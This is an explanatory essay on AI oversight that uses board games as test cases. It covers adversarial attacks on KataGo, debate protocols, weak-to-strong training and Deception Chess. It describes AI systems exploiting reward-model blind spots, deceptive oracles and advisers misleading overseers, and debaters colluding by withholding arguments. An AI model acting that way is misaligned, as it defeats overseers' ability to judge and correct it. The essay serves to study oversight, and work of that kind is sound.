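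KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but nobody is known to have exploited this weakness before the adversary did. People could recognise the blunder at once but had not found a position that produced it. This suggests dividing the work of oversight so that one AI system searches for another's failures and people judge what it finds. That division works only if people can recognise the failures, as anyone who can count liberties can in this case.

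### Why the ring looks safe

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. Wu suspects that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone.

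A simplified version shows how this could go wrong. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $m_i^{(t)}$ be the total that this stone passes to the next one after $t$ layers. The totals start at zero, and each stone adds its own liberties to what it receives:

$$m_i^{(t)}=\ell_i+m_{i-1}^{(t-1)}$$

In a row of stones, the total runs from one end to the other, so it includes each liberty once. A ring has no end, so the total keeps growing after it has gone all the way round. If the ring has $n$ stones and $L$ liberties, the total is $L$ after $n$ layers and $2L$ after $2n$ layers. A ring of 24 stones that is five moves from capture would seem to have ten liberties after 48 layers, even when they are counted in only one direction.

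To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training put little pressure on the network to learn this more complicated method. He is over 70 percent confident in the general explanation. In support of it, he found that the misjudgement consistently disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded. The adversary's creators also compared two positions that differed only by the stone closing the ring. KataGo's activations were similar up to layer 25 and diverged strongly in a few channels of layer 26. This narrows down where the error arises but does not show what the network computes there.

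The essay treats the attack as evidence against the natural abstractions hypothesis. Liberties are among the most basic concepts in Go, yet KataGo had apparently learned something that only resembles them. Wu answered that both ways of counting are simple and agree in almost every game, so a network may learn whichever is easier to compute. This makes the error less surprising, but an overseer could still have missed it. Because the two counts rarely differ, a probe trained on ordinary games would probably have scored well on liberties or the safety of groups, and it would not have revealed the exception.

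The case also shows a limit of ELK. A direct translator would accurately report KataGo's evaluation that the ring is safe, but that evaluation is wrong. Nothing in these experiments suggests that KataGo's network contains a better evaluation elsewhere, as Leela's did in its forgotten puzzles. The danger to the ring is part of $H-M$, the knowledge that only people have, so no method of extracting the machine's knowledge will recover it.

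### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions with the attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits. The team then trained the adversary further against the corrected networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

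In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had this defence, and tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the corrected KataGo. In the second, they trained a new Go program by self-play, using a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. A transformer can pass information directly between distant points, so it should not need to relay it through the points in between. The program was slower to train than a convolutional one, but with enough search it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

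They then trained new adversaries against every defended program. The table includes the two earlier results for comparison.

| Program under attack | Its visits per move | Type of attack | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Ring | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% |
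| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring, last adversary of the series | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. The rows differ in how long the adversaries trained, so the rise from 27 to 56 percent between December 2023 and May 2024 does not mean KataGo became easier to beat.

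In the "gift" attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. One of KataGo's inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids, so the network had the information it needed. The gift attack works less well than the ring attack against deeper search.

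In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo learned to win over 95 percent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. The next adversary then found a ring of a different size, or one with a different group inside it. People barely notice these differences and find all the variants about equally easy to stop, but KataGo apparently had to learn them almost one at a time. The defence still helped. Tseng and colleagues separately trained an adversary with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computation. It stalled at a 4 percent win rate once KataGo had 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won nearly every game against the undefended program.

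The vision transformer's losses suggest that convolution is not the whole explanation. Playing at 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an attack on a ring.

A later experiment makes self-play look less essential to this weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two fairly small networks only on a million games between strong human players. One network was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the original adversary in 720 games that began with a ring already on the board. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70 percent of games and against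 the mixed one in 24 percent. If a network that learned only from people makes the same mistake, the common cause may be that large rings are rare in every kind of training game, which was the other half of Wu's explanation.

The mixed network is an improvement, but it still evaluates rings poorly. Ju and colleagues had each network predict who would own the disputed stones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 1.07 for the mixed network and 2.58 for the convolutional one. Always predicting 0, for "undecided", would give an error of 1. Ju and colleagues also tested the mixed network against the old adversary, which they had not retrained, and most of the earlier defences passed that test too.

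According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support transformers came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in late August. The announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient but do not mention rings. The defeat of the vision transformer is a reason to doubt that the new design alone will fix the weakness to rings, although that program, unlike KataGo's networks, had no training on ring positions.

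### Whether these programs are superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes from the attack that the programs should not be called superhuman. One objection in the discussion was that the win is not quite the human's, because a computer found the exploit, using a sizeable fraction of KataGo's training budget and unlimited practice against a copy of its opponent. The reply was that someone who prepared with a computer and then beat Magnus Carlsen would still have beaten Carlsen. Nobody can memorise an answer to every position, so the computer has to supply an idea short enough to remember and general enough to use, and players call such an idea a strategy regardless of who thought of it. The same commenter doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a much weaker player could exploit, which seems the stronger point.

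Elo ratings cannot settle the matter, because they assume that strength forms a single scale. The adversary's 97.3 percent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of

$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.973}{0.027}\approx 623\text{ points}$$

Adding this to KataGo's own rating would rank the adversary as by far the best Go player in the world, yet it lost to a novice. KataGo's rating, by contrast, barely reflects the weakness, because it summarises games in which hardly anyone attacks a ring.

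The disagreement is partly about what "superhuman" means. KataGo gets superhuman results against ordinary opponents, including Shin Jin-seo, who needed a handicap to beat it. But it fails Tseng and colleagues' standard of human robustness, under which no opponent can lead a program into a losing blunder that a person would not make. Results against ordinary opponents are the relevant measure for someone who wants advice on a normal game, while robustness matters when an opponent or a training process searches for inputs on which the system fails.

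### Superhuman and perfect play

A superhuman program can still make mistakes, even when nobody is trying to trick it. In some games a solver can compute the best move in every position, so researchers can measure how far a program falls short of perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-type agents on two such games and checked their moves against solvers.

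In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four of their own. The agent chose a best move 78.5 percent of the time and made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games, usually within the first two moves. Some of these mistakes would not have changed the result, because the solver ranks fast wins above slow ones. But in the game that the paper examines closely, the agent repeatedly gave up a winning position. In 56 positions reached by random moves, it chose a best move 58.9 percent of the time.

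In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it together with every square below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The solver gives each position $s$ a Grundy number,

$$g(s)=\operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ is one move away from } s\}$$

where mex is the smallest non-negative integer that is missing from the set. A player who has to move in a position with $g=0$ will lose against perfect play, so a perfect player always leaves the opponent such a position when possible.

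On square boards, the agent did this on every winning turn of the games Kong and colleagues show. A person can also play perfectly on a square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each move in one by making the same move in the other. This strategy fails if the board is not square. On boards of 9 by 10 and 10 by 11, the agent matched the solver on 60.9 and 47.4 percent of moves respectively, and its first move was wrong in every game.

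Kong and colleagues then trained the agent to imitate both the solver's choices and its own search. On the larger Chomp board, it then played all 60 games perfectly, so the network could represent good play but self-play had not taught it. The agent still missed the best move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves. It had learned the positions that arise in its own games but had gaps elsewhere. KataGo's failure to recognise rings looks like a similar gap. The comparison is limited because Kong and colleagues measured their agents against solvers, which does not establish that the agents were better than people.

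Without a solver, such gaps are easy to overlook. Husna gives the example of Awari, a game of the mancala family. Researchers built a database of perfect play and found that two leading programs, which people had thought almost perfect, chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 percent of cases.

### Fortresses

Chess engines misjudge fortresses, and people can see the mistake without any special training. A fortress is a defensive arrangement that the other side cannot break, however many extra pieces it has. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White is far ahead in material but has no way through, and Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Stockfish, whose rating is over 800 points above the human record, evaluates the position as winning for White. Its evaluation changes only when the search gets close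 to the point where the game is drawn under the 50-move rule, which applies after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to the essay, Leela does no better on such positions.

This error harms Stockfish less than the ring harms KataGo. At worst, the engine heads for a position it rates as won and gets a draw, and the defender cannot turn the mistake into a win. But a person who relies on the evaluation, for instance to decide whether to trade into the position, gets a very confident wrong answer.

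A commenter on the essay explains why the problem has lasted. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change in a long series of games between versions of the engine to check that it does not weaken play. Fortresses are rare, so code that detects them has historically gained too little strength to justify the added complexity. The commenter thinks it would not be hard to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without the flaw. KataGo's official training involved a similar choice. Wu kept rings to a few tenths of a percent of the self-play games to preserve ordinary strength, while Tseng and colleagues, who cared more about robustness, devoted 18 percent of theirs to the adversary. Developers who select for average performance will tend to leave rare blunders in place, but an overseer might gladly give up some average strength to remove them.

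### AI helpers that judge other AI

The most practical dispute about the attack is over training in which one AI system judges another. Developers commonly collect human ratings of a system's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the system to score well with the reward model. The system is then in much the same position as the adversary, with the reward model in place of KataGo. If the reward model has a blind spot like the ring, the system may learn to exploit it by producing bad work that scores highly. The Go results add to this worry because KataGo was vulnerable despite its great strength.

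The reply is that people can keep correcting the reward model. When the system finds a blind spot, people see that its new outputs are bad and use their ratings to update the reward model. Developers can also penalise the system for straying far from its original behaviour, which makes strange exploits harder to reach. On this view, such schemes already tolerate faults in the helper, but need more human feedback when faults occur. Schemes in which several AI systems check or debate one another's work might tolerate faults in the same way.

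The defence experiments partly support both sides. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting KataGo against any fixed attack took little computation, as predicted in the reply. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as correcting them. But the corrections generalised badly, and a scheme that needs new human ratings for every small variation on an exploit could require a very large number of ratings. Those who worry about fragile helpers think the feedback needed might even grow exponentially with task difficulty. Nine rounds are too few to estimate how it grows.

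More feedback also does not help if people cannot recognise the exploit. Every correction to KataGo relied on someone knowing that the ring was lost, which is clear under the rules of Go once the stones are removed from the board. Scalable oversight is meant for work that people cannot judge unaided, where a bad output with a high score might never receive a bad rating. One proposal is to train the helper to answer "I don't know" when an input is unlike anything people have been able to rate, and to pass those cases to a slower and more careful process. Recognising an unfamiliar input is probably easier than judging it correctly, but researchers have not solved either problem. They could conveniently test the proposal in Go by training KataGo to report that it is unsure about rings, then training a new adversary to see whether it can still find positions in which KataGo is confident and wrong.

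## Oversight experiments played on a board

People could correct KataGo's errors about rings because the rules of Go settle who has won a game. The same rules made such programs possible. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, observe that no human player could tell AlphaZero what to play next. AlphaZero still reached superhuman strength because checking who has won a finished game takes very little computation.

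Most work, unlike a game of Go, has no final score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts contracts. It could make a mistake anywhere in a long document, and misplaced commas have already cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Having experts read the whole draft for every training example would be far too expensive. The researchers want a procedure that gives such work something like a final score, so that people can reward a good draft without reading all of it.

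### Debate as a game that a novice can judge

The experiments build on debate, a procedure that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems receive a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which provided the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so the debaters improve through self-play, as AlphaZero did.

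Irving and colleagues modeled debate on Go. A novice cannot evaluate a move that AlphaZero recommends. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with its best countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice counts the score. They describe AlphaZero's own training as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

A full explanation of why a move is good would cover every possible continuation, but a game follows only one. That one continuation is evidence about the others because each player could have left it at any point for something better. A debate about where to go on holiday works the same way. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only this last claim. If Alice had switched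 to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, she would have lost, because changing the subject concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

Let $H$ be the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that the judge accepts the first debater's answer to question $q$, and let $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the statements in order. With perfect play, the first debater wins exactly when

$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2\ \forall x_3\cdots\quad H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)=1$$

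In words, the debater has an opening statement and, for every possible reply, a further statement, and so on until the judge is convinced. This is the definition of a won position in a game, with the statements as moves and the judge as the rulebook. Irving and colleagues use the formula to compare debate with other kinds of supervision. A judge who can only check a finished answer can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. A judge of debates can in theory supervise everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

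Counting primes is a simple case. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below $2^{20}$ (about a million). She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge can therefore find out whether the full count was correct with some addition and one primality test.

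A single line of play shows which move is better only if both sides play almost perfectly. Strong Go programs still make small mistakes, and good moves often differ very little in value. If one move wins 51 percent of games and another wins 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is still about 0.7 percentage points after 10,000 games from each. A debate in Go can therefore expose a blunder, but it would be a poor way to rank two sound moves or to settle whether AlphaGo's shoulder hit was the best choice.

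Debate can also verify play that nobody understands. If one copy of the tablebase attacks and another defends in the 243-move win, a beginner can watch the decisive capture and accept that the position was winning, without knowing what any of the moves were for. An overseer who only has to decide whether a claim is true may need much less understanding than a player who wants to learn from it.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a judge, which was a network trained to recognise digits from six random pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and both chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent after a debate. Accuracy after a debate fell to 74.4 percent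 if the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance. The debaters had more information than the judge but were not better at reasoning, so the experiment tests only part of the problem an overseer faces.

### What debate needs from the judge and the debaters

Irving and colleagues' proposal rests on the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In Go this holds almost automatically, because anyone who finds the refutation can play it and it will count under the rules. A human judge, however, may reject a correct refutation because it conflicts with their existing beliefs. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary of the work, adds that people might not be clever enough to judge even the simplest disputed facts. It also warns that although self-play has worked well in Go, it is not guaranteed to find the best arguments elsewhere.

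The debaters must also be willing to use their best arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate for a slightly superhuman research assistant, including evidence that the debaters are not holding back. Two copies of a system might both avoid a strong counterargument that they would rather people didn't learn about, and then training would never reinforce its use. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to obtain such evidence robustly, and they limit their argument to settings where a few mistakes do little damage.

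AlphaZero has no incentive to hide a winning move, but two copies of a program can share a blind spot. If two copies of the 2022 version of KataGo had played on to settle whether a ring of stones was safe, both might have ignored the ring until the end, and a novice counting the score would have learned nothing about the danger. An opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo did find the attack, so it matters whether debaters train against each other on the disputed questions or rely only on what they learned earlier.

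### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument so that the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

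They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is hard to factor but easy to show is not prime. The dishonest debater argues in two steps that it is prime: it has no prime factor smaller than some number $X$, and none larger than $X$ apart from itself. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by changing $X$ and repeating the question. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof contains an error they can't locate.

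A judge might see through this example by noticing that one proof is much easier to check than the other. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a misleading one, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the claim supports the answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the argument probably rests on a false claim that helps their case, but even they don't know which claim it is. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 99 percent of the time.

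Experts are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments because they often know things for reasons they can't explain. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident on many more questions than those where they can justify that confidence to a layperson in a written argument. AlphaZero's value head is an extreme case. In chess, the obfuscated argument would be an attack that both programs rate as unsound although neither can find the defence. The attacker would win, and the novice would wrongly conclude that the attack was good.

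Theorists have proposed two ways around the problem. In the 2024 protocol, one debater writes out the complete argument and the other points to a single step, which a person then checks. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument gets. But a person must be able to verify the whole argument given enough time, and the debaters must be good at predicting what people would say about each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when a system's computation can't be written out as such an argument. If the strong form of the incompressibility argument is right, this is true of some of AlphaZero's play.

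*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the more recent protocol, which gives the two sides different jobs. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover must then pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so a prover gains nothing from an argument whose weak point is hidden from everyone. The estimator needs only about as much computation as the prover.

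The price is that the protocol rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an argument needs 20 independent claims to be true and the estimator gives each a probability of 95 percent. The product is only 36 percent, even if all 20 are in fact true and the prover has no way to show that 95 is too low. The theorem therefore promises a win to an honest prover only when small changes in these probabilities make little difference to the conclusion. A sharp chess combination, which fails if a single reply has been overlooked, is a natural example of an argument without this stability. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, which three of the authors found and fixed.)

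### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

These results describe what perfect or nearly perfect debaters would do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested a simpler method, which trains the strong system directly on its overseer's imperfect answers, to see whether the system would do better than the overseer. The experiment used small language models as stand-ins for people and larger ones as stand-ins for superhuman systems. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and are now old. One of the three kinds of task was chess.

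The team first trained a small model on 50,000 Lichess puzzles with correct solutions. This weak supervisor then labelled another 50,000 puzzles with the first move it would play, mistakes included, and the team trained a larger model on those labels. To measure how well the larger model could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct solutions. Each model received the game as a written list of moves and produced the next one without any search.

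The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor solves 40 percent of puzzles, the strong model trained on its labels solves 46 percent, and an identical strong model trained on correct solutions solves 70 percent. The model trained on the supervisor's labels has gained 6 of a possible 30 points, or 20 percent of the gap. A model that only reproduced its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

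| Task | Share recovered with plain training | Effect of a larger strong model | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Share falls | Going through intermediate models |
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest models | Share rises | Rewarding confident disagreement with the labels |
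| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | Extra training on the answers without the ratings |

The chess result is the discouraging one for oversight, because the benefit shrinks as the gap in ability between the system and its supervisor grows. Burns and colleagues improved the result by bootstrapping, in which each model in a chain supervises a slightly larger one. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping helped little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

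The difference may be partly due to the format. The language tasks were all yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, so even a very poor supervisor is right about half the time. That isn't true of chess puzzles, where a weak model's labels may be mostly wrong. Chess may also make the gap look too large. The ceiling model was trained on 50,000 correct solutions and may have gained some new chess skill from them. Weak labels can at best bring out skill the strong model already has, so no elicitation method could be expected to recover the new skill.

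The recovered share can also make weak supervision look better than it is. The models had seen many chess games during their original training, all between players rated at least 1800, so they could solve some puzzles before the experiment. In some cases, a strong model trained by a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. If the strong model in the example above had solved 50 percent before puzzle training, training on the weak labels would have lowered its score by 4 points, yet the result would still count as 20 percent recovered.

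Another test in the paper's appendix comes closer to testing the hope Christiano and colleagues considered for the SmartVault, that a system trained on cases people understand will also answer correctly in cases they don't. The team trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. Overall accuracy improved, but on the hard puzzles the models did about the same as before training, or slightly worse. Imitation of a supervisor's mistakes can't explain this failure, because every label was correct. On the language tasks, by contrast, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

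Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up probably makes oversight look easier than it will be. Their strong models were rather bad at imitating the weak ones, and larger models were worse at it, whereas a superhuman system trained on human writing might be very good at predicting human mistakes. To test how much this matters, they put the weak model's answer in the prompt of each language task, so that the strong model could imitate it by copying. The recovered share fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent, as the models became what ELK calls human simulators.

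There is little independent evidence for the chess pattern. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also reports that the share of the performance gap recovered is high when the gap is small and falls as the strong model grows. But it may add little as a replication, because it describes its findings in terms very similar to those of Burns and colleagues and also reports results for the ChatGPT preference task, for which they used OpenAI's private data.

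### A proposal for friendly and deceptive chess oracles

In weak-to-strong training, the strong model has no aim of its own, and its errors come from the labels. An overseer may also face an adviser that gives bad advice on purpose. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this by giving a chess player advice from a much stronger AI, called an oracle. The oracle is meant either to help the player win or to make them lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which kind of oracle they have.

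Some simple arithmetic shows what the experiment could measure. Let $w_0$ be the player's chance of winning without help, $w_+$ the chance if they follow a friendly oracle and $w_-$ the chance if they follow a deceptive one. A player who can't tell good advice from bad should follow it only if the probability that the oracle is friendly exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{w_0-w_-}{w_+-w_-}$$

With chances of 50, 80 and 20 percent, $p^*$ is one half. If the player still benefits from an oracle that is friendly only 20 percent of the time, they must accept good advice more often than bad. The gap between $p^*$ and the rate of friendliness at which advice stops helping would then measure skill at oversight separately from skill at chess.

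The same formula implies that a player in a nearly lost position should follow even an oracle that is probably unfriendly. If the chance of winning is 5 percent alone, 40 percent with a friendly oracle and 0 percent with an unfriendly one, the player does better by following any oracle with more than a one in eight chance of being friendly. Miller and colleagues say experiments should avoid such positions because they don't test the player's judgement. They also suggest having the player choose a move before hearing the advice, then allowing only that move or one the oracle proposed. This would show how often the advice changed the player's move.

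A deceptive oracle has to find moves that look good to a person but turn out badly several moves later, because the player would soon stop listening if its advice were obviously bad. It therefore needs to understand both people and chess. A friendly oracle can also struggle to persuade the player, because the strongest move often looks strange and the deceptive oracle could make any argument the friendly one makes. The friendly oracle may do better to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player can recognise as good.

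Whether a player should trust an adviser who has given good advice depends on what is at stake later. Miller and colleagues imagine a player who opens two doors, one after the other, with an oracle's advice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. If the oracle's first suggestion leads to the great prize, the player can trust the second, because a deceptive oracle would never give away the great prize just to keep the player from the small one. The result changes if another door hides a trap that works only on the second turn and does more harm than the great prize does good. A deceptive oracle will then give away the great prize to gain trust, so a good first suggestion no longer shows that the oracle is friendly. Chess is much more like the second game, because one blunder can undo 30 good moves.

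### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 an organiser who goes by Zane tried something similar with people as the advisers. In *Deception Chess*, a weak player faces a computer opponent and discusses each move online with three stronger players. One adviser is honest and the other two secretly want the player to lose. Zane was the honest adviser in the first game. The ratings in the table are rough, and Chess.com ratings run higher than US Chess Federation (USCF) ratings.

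| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, about 800–900 USCF | Max, new to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, about 1200–1300 USCF | Komodo 10, 1400 on Chess.com |
| Advisers | About 1500–1600 USCF | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Time used | About 2.5 hours | A little over 2 hours |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% sure that a dishonest one was the honest one | Sure that one was lying; picked out the other when told there were two |

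Alex won without working out whom to trust. He focused on judging moves, treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal and avoided positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to compare suggestions than to think of good moves himself, and he could tell he was playing better than usual. If the ratings are about right, he would have scored only 5 to 15 percent against this opponent on his own, so the advice probably helped him even though most of his advisers wanted him to lose.

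Luck also played a part. Aphyer, one of the dishonest advisers, planned to give good advice at first and betray Alex later, as the game with the trap door would suggest. The good advice won Alex's trust, and at one point Alex played Aphyer's move over the one the other two advisers preferred, without telling anyone beforehand. But the computer then made losing mistakes before Aphyer could do serious damage. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough.

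At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move. Aphyer, the dishonest adviser, also believed it was best and tried to steer Alex away from it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex heeded the warning and played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game. Because an honest adviser can report only what it believes, a method that identified Zane as honest with certainty would have led Alex to play a worse move here.

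Near the end, Zane suggested a pawn sacrifice to reach a simple winning ending, and everyone distrusted it. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should avoid recommending correct moves that look suspicious. Miller and colleagues had predicted this difficulty for the friendly oracle. An adviser that avoided such moves would start choosing its advice by what the player finds plausible, which might help the player win but would bring the adviser closer to the human simulator.

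In the second game, Max made his decisive mistake at move 22, when he captured a rook with his knight and left his queen open to capture. Blake, a dishonest adviser, had suggested the move, while Conor, the honest one, insisted that it was a terrible blunder. Max was running out of time and played it at once. Unlike Alex, he later identified both dishonest advisers correctly, though it isn't clear when he began to suspect them. The two players show that spotting a liar and rejecting a bad move are different skills, since a person can fail at either one and still succeed at the other.

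Two games can't establish how often a player in this position would win. With one win and one loss, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1 to 99 percent. The experiment also didn't include players with no advisers, or with only honest ones, for comparison. Max was confused about chess notation, and at move 15 he played a different pawn move from the one his advisers had suggested. Some readers thought this spoiled the experiment. Others replied that overseers will also be confused, short of time and prone to slips, and that good advisers ought to prevent such mistakes. Both sides have a point, but a loss caused by misread notation is weak evidence about deception.

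The advisers were people, only moderately stronger than Alex and with no practice at this kind of lying. Superhuman advisers could prepare traps that no club player would see. They might also be worse than people at some kinds of persuasion, as Aphyer suggested, so it is hard to say whether they would deceive a player more or less successfully overall. The wider skill gap in the second game did seem to favour the liars. Max could follow only a move or two ahead, and the discussion fell back on general principles. Each side could cite a principle, and Conor had trouble showing why his applied to the position.

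Debate in the original sense would have helped Conor, because he could have played the position out against the dishonest advisers while Max watched. If the player copies whichever side wins such games, the dishonest advisers can get their moves chosen only by playing well. Zane forbade test games on the grounds that nobody can test a plan for advanced AI before using it in the real world. The ban is hard to enforce, since two advisers who discuss a line move by move are nearly playing it out. But it makes the experiment a better model of the cases that worry people, in which the overseer must judge arguments without a final score.

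### Judging an adviser and learning from one

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles could trust strange-looking moves because the program always searched for the best one. Doing the same in Deception Chess would have been dangerous, because a strange move could be brilliant or a trap. Alex had to judge when to reject a move, and he did so fairly well without showing any sign of having learned new chess ideas.

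His method depended on having several advisers with different aims. Agreement among three people is informative when at least one of them is honest and they can't coordinate. It is much weaker evidence when the advisers are copies of one system, which may share both their blind spots and their reasons for hiding something. A cautious player also gives up the surprising moves that make a superhuman adviser worth consulting. The first game hardly tested this drawback, because the opponent was weak enough that the player could do without them.

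Zane never organised a third game, but later suggested replacing all the participants with language models that have access to chess engines of different strengths. This would allow thousands of games, with honest and dishonest advisers at every gap in strength, and the comparisons that the first two games lacked. Human players would still have to take part at some stage, since a method that protects a language model from bad advice may not protect a person.

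Larger studies have begun to measure oversight as a contest between unequal players, though not on a chessboard. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives Elo ratings to an overseer and to the system that tries to get past it, and analyses chains in which each overseer supervises a slightly stronger one, rather like bootstrapping in the chess puzzles. Every link has to hold, so if step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the whole chain succeeds with probability

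$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

A chain of three steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time succeeds 51 percent of the time. Longer chains make each step easier but add more places to fail, and in games that favour the stronger side the study finds that a single step is best. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which summarises this line of work, reports that success stayed below 52 percent when the system was 400 Elo points above the first overseer. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9 percent. Supervising a stronger system in these games therefore seems easier than beating it, but an overseer who fails about half the time could not safely approve anything important.

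## How a closed game differs from the settings overseers face

After a game of Deception Chess, the players could run an engine to find out which adviser had been right about each move. Overseers of general systems often can't find out whether a system was right, even years later. In a game, everyone also knows the agent's goal, the rules limit its actions, it has no reason to mislead anyone, and everything relevant is on the board. These differences make oversight look easier in games than it is for general systems. The effect of language is less clear, because a general system, unlike AlphaZero, can explain itself in words, which might help an overseer or fool them.

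### Results that anyone can reproduce

Suppose AlphaZero recommends a sacrifice that its overseer doesn't understand. The overseer can have two copies of the program play on from that position many times and count the wins. If we ignore draws, the number of independent playouts needed to estimate the chance of winning $p$ to within $d$, with 95 percent confidence, is

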